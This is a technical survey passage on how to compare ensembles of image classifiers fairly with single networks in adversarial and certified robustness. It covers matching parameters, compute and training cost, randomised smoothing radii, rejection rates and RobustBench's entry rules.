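The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The table compares an ensemble of N separately trained members with one member.

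| Resource | Ensemble of N, compared with one member | Claim for which it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Inference computation | N times as much | the system is the best use of a fixed budget at test time |
| Latency | about the same on N processors, up to N times as long on one | the system can answer in real time |
| Parameters | N times as many | the system fits in limited storage, or splitting a network beats widening it |
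| Memory for intermediate results | the same if members run in turn, N times as much if they run together | the system fits on a phone or other small device |
| Training computation | N times as much, and more for some joint methods | the method is cheap to train |
| Training data | the same, unless members see different data | the training method is better |
| Tuning runs | often more | the training method is better |

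Training data used to be easy to count, because everyone trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training now often adds synthetic images from generative models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their best network on 300 million of them. If each of an ensemble's five members trains on a different 50 million synthetic images, the ensemble has learned from 250 million. A single network trained on 50 million is then not only smaller than the ensemble but has also learned from less data.

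Tuning matters because authors usually report their best run. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of five runs averages about 0.35 points above the mean, and the best of 50 about 0.7. A larger single network also needs its own settings, since the best learning rate for a narrow network may be wrong for a wide one. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) handles this by searching the same grid of settings for every network size.

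### One wider network of the same size

The most common match for an ensemble is a single network with the same number of parameters. To find its width, consider a convolutional layer with r × r filters, $c_{\text{in}}$ input channels and $c_{\text{out}}$ output channels. It has

$$r^2 \, c_{\text{in}} \, c_{\text{out}}$$

weights, and it uses each of them once at every position in the image. If every layer becomes s times as wide, both channel counts grow by a factor of s, so the parameters and the computation grow by s². A single network of width W therefore matches N members of width w when

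$$W^2 = N w^2, \quad\text{or}\quad W = w\sqrt{N}.$$

Two networks with a width factor of 10 have about as many parameters as one with a width factor of 14.1. By Chirkova and colleagues' count, a wide residual network with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 has 36.8 million parameters, so two have 73.6 million. A single network with a width factor of 14 would have about 72 million.

| Number of members | One network that matches members of width 10 | Members that together match one network of width 10 |
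|---|---|---|
| 2 | width 14.1 | width 7.1 |
| 3 | width 17.3 | width 5.8 |
| 4 | width 20 | width 5 |
| 5 | width 22.4 | width 4.5 |
| 16 | width 40 | width 2.5 |

The rule is approximate because the first layer always has three input channels and the last always has one output per class, but the error is small in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues list 82-layer networks with width factors of 4, 12 and 16, which have 20, 178 and 316 million parameters. By the rule, the two wider networks should have 9 and 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest, and they have 8.9 and 15.8 times as many. By the same rule, the wider network in Grefenstette's 2018 experiment, with a width factor of 15, had about an eighth more parameters than the pair it tied with.

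Authors can add layers instead. In Bartoldson and colleagues' list, going from 28 to 58 layers at a width factor of 12 raises the parameter count from 53 to 122 million. But layers run one after another, so adding more increases latency. Chirkova and colleagues avoided this option because very deep networks are often harder to train.

#### Why everything can't be equal at once

An ensemble of four 28-layer networks of width 10 has as many parameters as one 28-layer network of width 20 and uses the same amount of computation for inference. Training computation is also equal if every network trains for the same number of steps.

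The memory for intermediate results doesn't match, because it grows with the width, not its square. Four members running together need twice as much as the wide network (4 × 10 against 20), while four members running in turn need half as much. Latency doesn't match either, because four processors can each run one member with almost no communication, whereas processors that share a wide network have to exchange results at every layer. But on a single processor, many small operations can leave more of it idle than a few large ones. According to *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020), a few smaller networks train and run only moderately slower than one wide network of the same total size.

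No choice of width removes all these differences, so the practical approach is to match the resource named in the claim and report the others beside it.

### Other ways to match

An ensemble can also shrink until it uses about as much of some resource as a single network.

| Method | Matches one network in | Usually still costs more in |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller or pruned members | total parameters | tuning, sometimes latency |
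| Random choice of one member | inference computation | storage, training |
| Members run in turn until the answer is clear | average inference computation, at best | storage, training, the slowest inputs |
| Distillation into one network | inference computation, parameters | training |
| Averaged weights from separate runs | inference computation, parameters | training |

Choosing a member at random is the easiest to implement but the hardest to evaluate, since several published gains disappeared under better attacks.

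A cascade runs ensemble members in turn and stops once the prediction seems certain enough, so easy images use only one or two members. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) reports that cascades greatly reduced the computation of ImageNet ensembles without lowering accuracy on clean images. An attacker could make the first member confident in a wrong answer so that the others never run, or make every member uncertain so that they all run. A robustness table should therefore give the average computation on clean images, the average under attack, and the maximum.

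Distillation trains a new network to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. The new network has its own weaknesses, so evaluators have to attack it directly rather than rely on the ensemble's score.

Averaging the weights within one training run takes almost no extra compute. At every step, Bartoldson and colleagues keep 99.5% of the running average and add 0.5% of the current weights. Because this is now part of a standard recipe for single networks, a comparison should use it for both the defence and the ensemble, or for neither.

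#### A pruned ensemble with the size of one pruned network

Pruning deletes the weights that seem least important. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, used it to build an ensemble with no more parameters in total than a single pruned network. They pruned one adversarially trained network in 12 ways, using four measures of importance and three parts of the training data. They removed about 95% of the weights from each candidate, so that several together would still meet a target of 80% fewer weights than the original network.

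Twelve candidates can form 4,083 teams of two or more. Jung and Song looked for a small team whose members rarely fail together. If $p_{\text{one}}$ is the probability that an attack fools a randomly chosen member and $p_{\text{two}}$ the probability that it fools two randomly chosen members, their diversity score is

$$1 - \frac{p_{\text{two}}}{p_{\text{one}}}.$$

The score is 0 if members always fail together and 1 if no two ever fail together. They then trained the chosen team's members together and ran them as a cascade. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. HARP is the single-network pruning method that did best under AutoAttack.

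| System | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack | Inference speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, not pruned | 11.2 million | 87.05% | 48.02% | 1.00× |
| One network, pruned with HARP | 2.2 million | 83.84% | 45.36% | 1.81× |
| Pruned ensemble | 2.2 million | 86.13% | 48.13% | 1.86× |

At equal size and about equal speed, the ensemble scores 2.8 points higher than HARP, and it ties with a network that has five times as many parameters. With a different base network, VGG-16, it scores 1.8 points higher than the best pruned network but one point lower than the unpruned network. When Jung and Song pruned 95% of the weights instead of 80%, the ensemble was no longer the best system under AutoAttack. Removing 80% of the weights less than doubled the speed, so parameter count is only a rough guide to running time.

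Training is not matched, because the ensemble needed 12 rounds of pruning, a selection step and joint training with two extra terms, one that penalises confident mistakes and one that keeps the members sparse. Without the first term, AutoAttack accuracy falls to 36.37%, and without the second it falls to 31.59%. Jung and Song attribute the second drop to the ensemble having to be smaller to fit within the parameter limit. Both figures are far below HARP's, so combining pruned networks is not enough by itself to beat a single one. A single pruned network trained with the same terms would show how much of the 2.8 points comes from using several networks.

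At 50% pruning, the cascade ran faster than the full ensemble and scored higher under AutoAttack, 52.35% against 50.76%. Jung and Song suggest that this is because a larger ensemble has more conflicts between its members. But the cascade's stopping rule gives an attack no smooth gradient to follow, which could also explain the higher score. Ruling that out would require an attack designed for the cascade.

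### Partial matches in training time

Ensembles with the same number of members and the same architecture can take very different amounts of time to train. Yang and colleagues timed 200 epochs of training for three ResNet-20s on one GPU.

| Training of three members | Hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 |
| ADP | 2.0 |
| GAL | 7.5 |
| DVERGE | 10.5 |
| Adversarial | 11.5 |

All five ensembles need essentially the same computation at inference, so a table that lists only the number of members would show them as equal. DVERGE and adversarial training also have nearly equal training times, so their comparison is one of the fairest in that study. However, DVERGE starts from a trained ordinary ensemble, and including that ensemble's training probably brings the total closer to 11.5 hours. DVERGE's training time should also grow faster than the number of members, because each member learns from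 the weaknesses of every other, which makes six pairings for three members and 56 for eight.

A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 would take about 3.8 hours to train, a third of 11.5 hours. If a table compares it with a three-member DVERGE ensemble, the ensemble therefore has almost three times the training time and three times the inference computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for an adversarial training update with ten attack steps at nine times that of an ordinary update. A rough count of passes gives nearly the same figure. If a forward pass, the gradients for the pixels and the gradients for the weights each take one unit of compute, an ordinary update takes three units. The ten attack steps need no weight gradients, so they take 20 units. A TRADES update on both the clean and the attacked images adds six, for a total of 26 units, or 8.7 ordinary updates. By this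 count, nine undefended networks take about as much compute to train as one adversarially trained network of the same size, but nine times as much to run.

#### Faster to train, but not always smaller

Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, choose to compare ensembles on training time. They train five small networks in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and report better robust accuracy than one large adversarially trained network in a fraction of its training time.

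The method saves time in several ways. The members are small, and each starts from the weights of the previous one. On CIFAR-10, the early members train for only 10, 20 and 40 epochs, and the last two train for 80 and 160. When the attack perturbs an image to train a new member, the method reuses the earlier members' outputs on the clean image instead of running them again. This saves computation, but the training attack never accounts for how a perturbation affects the earlier members.

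The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with ten restarts. ResNets of this kind usually have the same width at every depth, so the total number of layers is a rough guide to inference computation.

| System | Layers in total | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-110 | 110 | 69.0% | 63.4% | 46.0% | 28.9% |
| Five ResNet-20s, boosted | 100 | 69.2% | 62.7% | 45.6% | 27.4% |
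| Five ResNet-32s, boosted | 160 | 70.1% | 64.6% | 47.4% | 29.7% |

The ensemble that beats the single network at every limit is also about 45% larger than that network at test time. The other ensemble, which is slightly smaller than the single network, trails it at three of the four limits. At 8/255, linear interpolation between the two ensembles gives 45.9% for an ensemble with 110 layers, which ties with the single network. On MNIST, however, ensembles with 60 and 90 layers in total beat a ResNet-110 at all three limits tested.

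The CIFAR-10 results support the claim that boosting reaches a given robust accuracy with less training, but not that it is better at equal size. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that many ensemble members would add memory and computation at inference, and suggest distillation as a remedy.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Chirkova and colleagues tested whether an ensemble has higher clean accuracy than a single network with the same total number of parameters. They compared one network with ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and more, making the members narrower as their number grew. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide as the standard one, reached 82.52%, while the standard network reached 80.60%. Splitting helped for every architecture and dataset they tried, except at the smallest parameter budgets.

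Their explanation is that a network gains less and less from extra width. Widening a small network corrects errors that all copies of it would share, which averaging copies can't correct. Once extra width helps little, averaging can still reduce the errors that differ between training runs. The best split therefore tends to be several medium-sized networks rather than one huge network or many tiny ones.

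Studies that match computation instead of parameters found the same crossover. In *Wisdom of Committees*, two EfficientNet-B5s matched the ImageNet accuracy of one EfficientNet-B7 with about half the FLOPs, but single models won at small budgets. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020) puts the crossover at about EfficientNet-B3, with ensembles of the smallest model, B0, clearly worse than a single B1. *Memory Bounded Deep Convolutional Networks* (2014) had already compared one network with two at the same total number of weights. One sparse network with about 146,000 weights scored 75.85%, and two with half as many each scored 77.40%.

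#### The case for the larger network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a larger single network can achieve the same gains as an ensemble. They tested models on shifted data, meaning images collected separately from the training set or altered with blur, fog or similar corruptions. A single network's accuracy on ordinary images largely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same relationship, so their diversity gave them no extra protection. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a wider single network also showed their largest improvements over one ResNet-18 on the same images.

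That wider network was four times as wide as a ResNet-18, so by the square rule it had about sixteen times as many parameters as one ensemble member, or four times as many as the whole ensemble. Abe and colleagues chose it because its accuracy was similar to the ensemble's, which suits their question about whether ensembles have a special kind of robustness. The result shows that some larger network can replace the ensemble, but not that a network of equal size can.

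Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, do match the size, but for a much simpler model:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \phi(\omega_i, x)\,\theta_i .$$

The D features φ are random and fixed, and training only sets their weights θ. When D exceeds the number of training examples, the model can fit every example exactly. Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same prediction at every point as one model with infinitely many features. They also show that when a finite ensemble and a single model have the same total number of parameters, their predictions are close with high probability. In experiments with small neural networks on housing data, the difference between a large ensemble and a very wide network also shrank once the ensemble members had enough capacity,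 though less sharply.

If the theory described image networks exactly, Chirkova and colleagues should have found a tie, but they found a lead of almost two points. The theory leaves out the fact that image networks learn their features, so neither result refutes the other.

#### What changes under attack

Nearly all of this evidence concerns clean or shifted images. A shifted dataset is the same for every model, whereas an attacker searches for the worst image for each system separately. Dern and colleagues' result for infinite models would carry over to attacked images, because two functions that agree at every point have the same robust accuracy. Their result for finite models limits the difference at a given test point, but an attacker can search the whole neighbourhood for a point where the difference matters. Their theory also assumes ordinary training.

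Adversarial training could raise the budget at which an ensemble starts to beat a single larger network. On clean images, ensembles win once extra width stops helping, but width still helps adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at sizes where clean accuracy is close to its maximum.

The few direct tests gave mixed results. Grefenstette and colleagues compared pairs of networks with a single network of similar size, and found that a separately trained pair tied with it and a jointly trained pair beat it. In the 2022 margin-boosting experiment, however, a jointly trained ensemble lost to a single network of similar size. At most, these results show that separately trained copies have no clear advantage over an equally large network under attack, and that special training sometimes gives an ensemble an advantage.

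### Replace exact matching with a curve

A matched pair compares the methods at only one budget, and the crossovers show that the result can reverse at another. A curve of robust accuracy against computation covers a range of budgets and doesn't require a network of exactly the right size.

Suppose single networks that use 1, 2 and 4 units of inference computation score 52%, 54% and 56%, so that each doubling adds two points. An ensemble of three small networks uses 3 units and scores 54.5%. The curve for single networks at 3 units gives

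$$52 + 2\log_2 3 = 55.2\%,$$

so the ensemble is 0.7 points below a single network with the same computation. Reading the curve in the other direction, a single network would need about 2.4 units to reach 54.5%, so the ensemble uses about a quarter more computation than necessary. These numbers are invented, but three single networks of different widths are enough to make such an estimate for a real ensemble.

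The horizontal axis should show the resource that the claim is about. That is inference computation for a claim about deployment, and training computation for a claim about achieving robustness with little training. The ranking can change between the two, because a small network trained for a long time uses little computation at inference but a lot in training.

#### What an ensemble's own curve looks like

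Saligrama and Leclerc (2020), in *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, trained ResNet-18s from different random starting weights on ℓ2 perturbations of CIFAR-10 images and averaged up to 16 of these networks.

| Members | Clean | PGD, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.30% | 68.73% | |
| 2 | 88.92% | 71.19% | 2.46 |
| 4 | 89.07% | 72.53% | 1.34 |
| 8 | 89.36% | 73.08% | 0.55 |
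| 16 | 89.18% | 73.37% | 0.29 |

Each doubling of computation adds about half as much as the one before. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Saligrama and Leclerc reported the best configurations from five runs and used PGD rather than AutoAttack.

An ensemble can also use its extra computation to improve clean accuracy. Eight members trained at a limit of 0.22 had 68.79% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.5, the same as one network trained at 0.5. Their clean accuracy was 93.95%, compared with 88.30% for the single network. A plot of robust accuracy alone would show no gain from eight times the computation, so it needs clean accuracy beside it.

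#### The curve for single networks

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with size and data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack with

$$L = \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E' ,$$

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. E′ is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also get about 90% of the attacked images right, because some perturbations change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

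With one of their better image generators, the best network size for a training budget C grew as $C^{0.56}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.43}$. With the training budget of a five-member ensemble, a single network should therefore be about 2.5 times as large as one member and train on twice as many images. The √N rule would make it five times as large with the same data. Comparing the ensemble with a single network that has the same total number of parameters tests whether splitting the parameters among members works better than widening one network, but that single network may be a poor use of the ensemble's training budget.

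Even record-holding networks can be inefficient. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robust accuracy with 20% less training computation and 70% less inference computation by choosing a better balance of network size and data. An ensemble that beats one inefficient network may still have lower robust accuracy than a well-chosen single network that uses the same computation.

#### How much an ensemble has to gain

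Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, plot AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 against training computation. The line they fit to earlier defences, which are single networks of various sizes, rises by 4.21 points for every tenfold increase in computation. An ensemble of N separately trained members uses N times the training computation of one member, so it has to beat a single member by about $4.21 \log_{10} N$ points to match that rate of improvement.

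| Members | Gain needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 8 | 3.8 points |

The three-member ensembles of Devvrit and colleagues fall on both sides of the line, with gains of 2.3 points for TRADES and 0.8 for MART. Saligrama and Leclerc's ensembles beat the line's 1.3 points per doubling at two members, about equal it at four and gain much less at eight. This suggests that a defender with more computation than about four networks require should make the members larger instead of adding more. The comparison is only a rough guide, because their results are for ℓ2 while the line is for ℓ∞ and reflects larger datasets as well as larger networks. Authors who can train a few single networks of their own should use the curve from those networks instead.

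A curve also overstates robustness if the attack is weak. Stalder and colleagues' defence adds random noise to each image and then smooths it. With a small network, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24%, but a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over the noise reduced this to 62.36%, removing more than half of the apparent gain. The fitted line for their defence uses the standard version. They acknowledge that gradient masking may explain part of the improvement.

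## Compare certified results on equal terms

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes a model's prediction for an image. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can't inflate it because it involves no attack. A comparison can still be unfair if one defence uses more networks or the two defences compute their scores differently.

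The proof also has to cover the ensemble as a whole. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that the usual certificate for a cascade is unsound, even though it relies on valid certificates for the members. Suppose a cascade returns the answer of the first member that can certify its own prediction. For one image, the first member fails and the second certifies "cat". For an altered image within the certified radius, the first member might certify "dog", which would change the cascade's answer despite its certificate.

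### The radius in randomised smoothing

Most of the certified ensembles discussed here use randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let p be a lower bound on the winning class's share of all possible noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p is above 1/2, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

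$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the radius from about 0.42 to 0.64.

Nobody can compute the share exactly for a neural network, so evaluators classify a sample of noisy copies, usually 100,000, and set p to a lower confidence bound on the share, usually at 99.9%. If p is not above 1/2, the system abstains and the image counts as uncertified. If the winning class gets 90% of the copies at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.55 with 1,000 copies and 0.63 with 100,000, and it can't exceed 0.64 however many copies are used. A better classifier can raise that limit by increasing the share itself, whereas more copies only tighten the bound.

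### Why averaging increases the radius

Noise makes a network's margin for the correct class vary across noisy copies of an input. If the margin is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the network is right on a share Φ(μ/s) of the copies, which gives a radius of σμ/s. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) models an ensemble that averages the logits of k similar networks. Averaging leaves the mean margin unchanged but reduces the variance caused by noise. The radius therefore grows by a factor of √(k/(1 + ζ(k − 1))), where ζ is the correlation between the members' responses to the same noise. Averaging moved the decision boundary by the same factor in the earlier linear model. With three members and ζ = 0.5, a share of 0.80 rises to 0.85 and the radius rises from 0.42 to 0.52. If the wrong class wins on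 most copies, averaging lowers the correct class's share instead.

The ensemble has to combine its members' outputs on each noisy copy before the evaluator counts the answers. If the evaluator counted each member's answers separately and averaged the shares, three members with shares of 80% each would still average 80%.

### Published gains and their cost

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) introduced SWEEN, which averages the members' outputs with learned weights. Horváth and colleagues used equal weights. The table gives the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The number of passes includes the 100 copies per member used to identify the leading class before the main count. "One network" is the best member for SWEEN and, for Horváth and colleagues, the network that did best on separate images.

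| Ensemble | Training | Passes per image | One network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEEN, 3 small ResNets | noisy images | 300,300 | 0.556 | 0.630 |
| SWEEN, 6 ResNets of different depths | noisy images | 600,600 | 0.574 | 0.680 |
| SWEEN, 8 ResNet-110s | noisy images | 800,800 | 0.581 | 0.691 |
| Horváth, 10 ResNet-110s | noisy images | 1,001,000 | 0.535 | 0.648 |
| Horváth, 10 ResNet-110s | Consistency | 1,001,000 | 0.708 | 0.756 |
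| Horváth, 10 ResNet-110s | SmoothAdv | 1,001,000 | 0.707 | 0.730 |

One network needs only 100,100 passes. Consistency training penalises a network for giving different predictions on different noisy copies of an image, and SmoothAdv is adversarial training for smoothed classifiers. The ten-member ensembles gain 21% when trained on noisy images alone, but 7% with Consistency and 3% with SmoothAdv. This fits the variance explanation, because averaging has less variance to reduce when a network's predictions are already consistent.

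Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) studied ensembles of three networks in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.5, one SmoothAdv network had a certified accuracy of 21.9%, three averaged networks had 24.2%, and three trained jointly with a method called DRT had 30.3%. Averaging alone gained more than two points in 10 of the paper's 18 CIFAR-10 comparisons, and as much as 6.2 points in one, although the paper describes this gain as usually below two points.

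DRT rewards larger margins and penalises the length of the sum of two members' gradients. As with TRS, a single network trained that way might get part of the gain, but the comparison doesn't include one. On ImageNet, DRT lowered the clean accuracy of the averaged SmoothAdv ensemble from 55.2% to 49.8% and did better only at radii of 1.5 and above. According to *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), DRT also takes more computation than the DRT paper's word "lightweight" suggests, because it trains fully trained networks for another 150 epochs.

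*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies the theory of smoothed majority-vote ensembles. Other recent papers try to reduce the compute needed for certification. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with one network, so an ensemble of three networks of the same size would need about 4,500.

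### Comparisons at equal passes

Horváth and colleagues also gave the single network ten times as many noisy copies, so that it used as many passes as the ten-member ensemble.

| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | One network, 100,000 copies | One network, 1,000,000 copies | Ten networks, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images: average radius | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
| Noisy images: certified at radius 1 | 22.0% | 22.4% | 29.8% |
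| Consistency: average radius | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| Consistency: certified at radius 1 | 36.0% | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| Consistency: certified at radius 2 | 0% | 14.6% | 0% |

The ensemble keeps most of its lead with networks trained on noisy images, but with Consistency training its lead in average radius shrinks from 0.048 to 0.004. The remaining lead could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviation between random seeds was 0.005 in a related experiment with smaller networks at σ = 0.25.

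The single network catches up mainly on images that it already classifies very reliably. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the confidence bound p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 1.91. A million copies raise that limit to 2.17. The higher limit increases the average radius but hardly changes certified accuracy at a radius of 1, where the ensemble still leads by 2.2 points, or 11 of the 500 test images. Reporting only the average radius could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from reporting only certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

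On ImageNet, with three Consistency-trained networks at σ = 1, matching the number of passes cut the ensemble's lead in average radius from 0.086 to 0.048.

Methods that use the same number of passes can still need different amounts of training. SWEEN avoids this problem because its three small networks together have 36% fewer parameters than one ResNet-110, use 35% fewer FLOPs per noisy copy and take 31% less time to train. Their average certified radius was larger than ResNet-110's when both were trained on noisy images (0.630 against 0.573), and about the same when both were trained with MACER, a method that directly enlarges the certified radius (0.727 against 0.726). But ResNet-110 is a weak baseline, and a wider network would be a harder test. In the experiments of Horváth and colleagues, a single ResNet-20 trained on noisy images did as well as a single ResNet-110 (0.534 against 0.535),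 so the extra layers made almost no difference.

Ensemble members can also share most of their network. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers* reports that one network with five heads had a larger average certified radius, in some settings, than ensembles of up to ten separate networks. The heads were also trained with a special method, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing the network.

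If an ensemble is certified with faster sampling, the single network should be too. Horváth and colleagues stop sampling once an image has clearly passed or failed at a chosen radius, and they report that a ten-member ensemble can then take less time to certify than a single network without early stopping. For Consistency-trained ResNet-110s at a radius of 0.25 and σ = 0.25, their timings imply about 37 minutes for the ensemble with early stopping, compared with just over four hours for the single network without it and about seven minutes with it. The ensemble certifies 70.4% of images and the single network 66.0%, so the ensemble gains 4.4 percentage points for five times the computation when both use early stopping.

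### Different ways to compute the radius

Two papers can report different radii for the same classifier. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) assumes the worst case, in which a single rival class gets all the remaining copies. A tighter formula also uses an upper bound q on the second-largest share:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the second formula never gives a smaller radius than the first and can certify an image even when p is below 1/2. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first formula gives 0.13 and the second 0.27. Both are in current use, the first in *RRISE* and the second in *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness. An ensemble scored with the second formula would have an advantage over a single network scored with the first, even if p and q were the same for both.

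The noise level also matters, because more noise allows larger radii but usually lowers clean accuracy. Yang, Li and colleagues plot the best result from three noise levels at each radius, so a single curve may combine three separately trained systems. This is fair if both sides' results are plotted this way, but no single system then achieves the whole curve.

The kind of guarantee can also differ. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the shares and then calibrates its predictions once. Guarantees from such calibration generally hold for a large proportion of images rather than for each image separately, so a table that mixes them with per-image confidence bounds needs a note.

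### When the ensemble may refuse to answer

An ensemble can reject an image when its members disagree. If rejections don't count as errors in a table, the ensemble can avoid errors by rejecting images, which an ordinary single classifier can't do.

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, certified ensembles on MNIST at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. They calculated bounds on every output a network could produce within the limit, without using random noise. Their largest ensemble had ten networks, each trained to resist attacks on images of one digit. The ensemble either averaged its members' outputs or rejected the image unless all ten agreed. The single network was trained to resist attacks on every digit.

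| System | Certified | Right, not certified | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 72.7% | 22.3% | none | 5.0% |
| Ten, averaged | 85.6% | 12.9% | none | 1.5% |
| Ten, unanimous | 85.4% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 0.1% |

For the unanimous ensemble, the paper's text gives 853 images certified, 48 right but not certified, 97 rejected and 1 wrong, which add up to 999 of the 1,000 test images. The 85.4% in the paper's results table implies 854 certified images, which brings the total to 1,000, so 853 is probably a misprint.

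A second inconsistency is harder to resolve. Jonas and Evans prove that every image certified for the averaged ensemble is also certified for the unanimous one, because the members can't all agree on the same wrong class if the correct class wins the average. The unanimous ensemble should therefore certify at least 85.6%. They may have used a weaker certification method for it or left out images that it rejected before any attack.

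#### Ranking with rejections counted

On unaltered images, the unanimous ensemble has an error rate of 0.1% if rejections don't count as errors, by far the lowest of the three. If they do, its rate is 9.8%, the highest. More generally, if each rejection counts as c wrong answers, the unanimous ensemble's weighted error rate is (0.1 + 9.7c)%, compared with 5.0% for the single network and 1.5% for the averaged ensemble. It beats the single network only if c is below about 0.5, and the averaged ensemble only if c is below about 0.14.

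The effect on the certified results is much larger. Jonas and Evans count an image as certified for the unanimous ensemble if no permitted perturbation makes all ten members choose the same wrong class, so an attacker may still be able to make the ensemble reject a certified image. For the single network and the averaged ensemble, a certificate guarantees that the answer stays correct.

The unanimous ensemble can guarantee a correct answer only if all ten members stay correct under every permitted perturbation. The member trained to protect images of the digit 3 has a certified accuracy of 8.5% over all digits, so the same certification method could not certify the whole ensemble above that. The true figure is probably close to zero, because each member protects a different digit. Under this stricter rule, the unanimous ensemble falls from 85.4% to far below the single network's 72.7%, while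 the averaged ensemble stays at 85.6%.

#### Letting the single network reject too

A single network can reject images when its confidence is low. To match the unanimous ensemble on unaltered images, it would have to reject 9.7% of them, including 98% of those it misclassifies. If the rejected images included only 80% of its errors, it would still give wrong answers on 1.0% of images. That is ten times the unanimous ensemble's rate but lower than the averaged ensemble's 1.5%. The averaged ensemble could also reduce its errors by rejecting low-confidence images.

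The matching rule for attacked images would count an image as certified if no permitted perturbation makes the network give a wrong answer confidently enough to avoid rejection. This can only raise the single network's 72.7%, but Jonas and Evans did not measure by how much. A fair table would compare the errors and certified shares of all three systems at the same rejection rate on unaltered images.

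## How leaderboards and papers mark ensemble entries

Most readers see an ensemble only as a row in someone else's table, and how the table marks that row affects what they can conclude from it. For image classifier defences, the most important leaderboard is RobustBench. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 table for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 ranked 98 defended models and one undefended network in a single list. Three of the 98 were ensembles, in 6th, 8th and 71st place.

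### What RobustBench admits and displays

Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if its gradients with respect to the input are generally nonzero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not run an optimisation loop to produce that output. They chose these conditions because defences that break them often make attacks fail without becoming more robust, and no standard attack works reliably on all such defences.

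These rules don't mention ensembles, but whether an ensemble passes depends on how it combines its members' outputs. An average of probabilities or logits passes. A plain majority vote fails the first condition, and a randomised ensemble fails the second. "Ensemble everything everywhere", the disputed defence that combines a network's layers, also fails the second because it adds random noise to its inputs. A cascade seems to pass, although its stopping rule can mislead a gradient attack. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may bias the leaderboard, so an ensemble's absence from it is not evidence that the ensemble is weak.

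New entries also need a public paper and a copy of the trained weights, which the maintainers may keep private. Neither the conditions nor these requirements limit how many networks or parameters an entry has, or how much computation it uses.

Each row then gives the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the lowest robust accuracy known from any evaluation, a warning about unreliable evaluation, whether the model used extra training data, the architecture and the venue. Some rows have a short note under the paper's title. The leaderboard ranks entries by the lowest known robust accuracy, which for most entries is the AutoAttack result.

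#### The column for extra data

Croce and colleagues give extra data its own column because it clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy. They put other factors that strongly affect the results, such as pruning or fast training, in the notes, where ensembles also appear.

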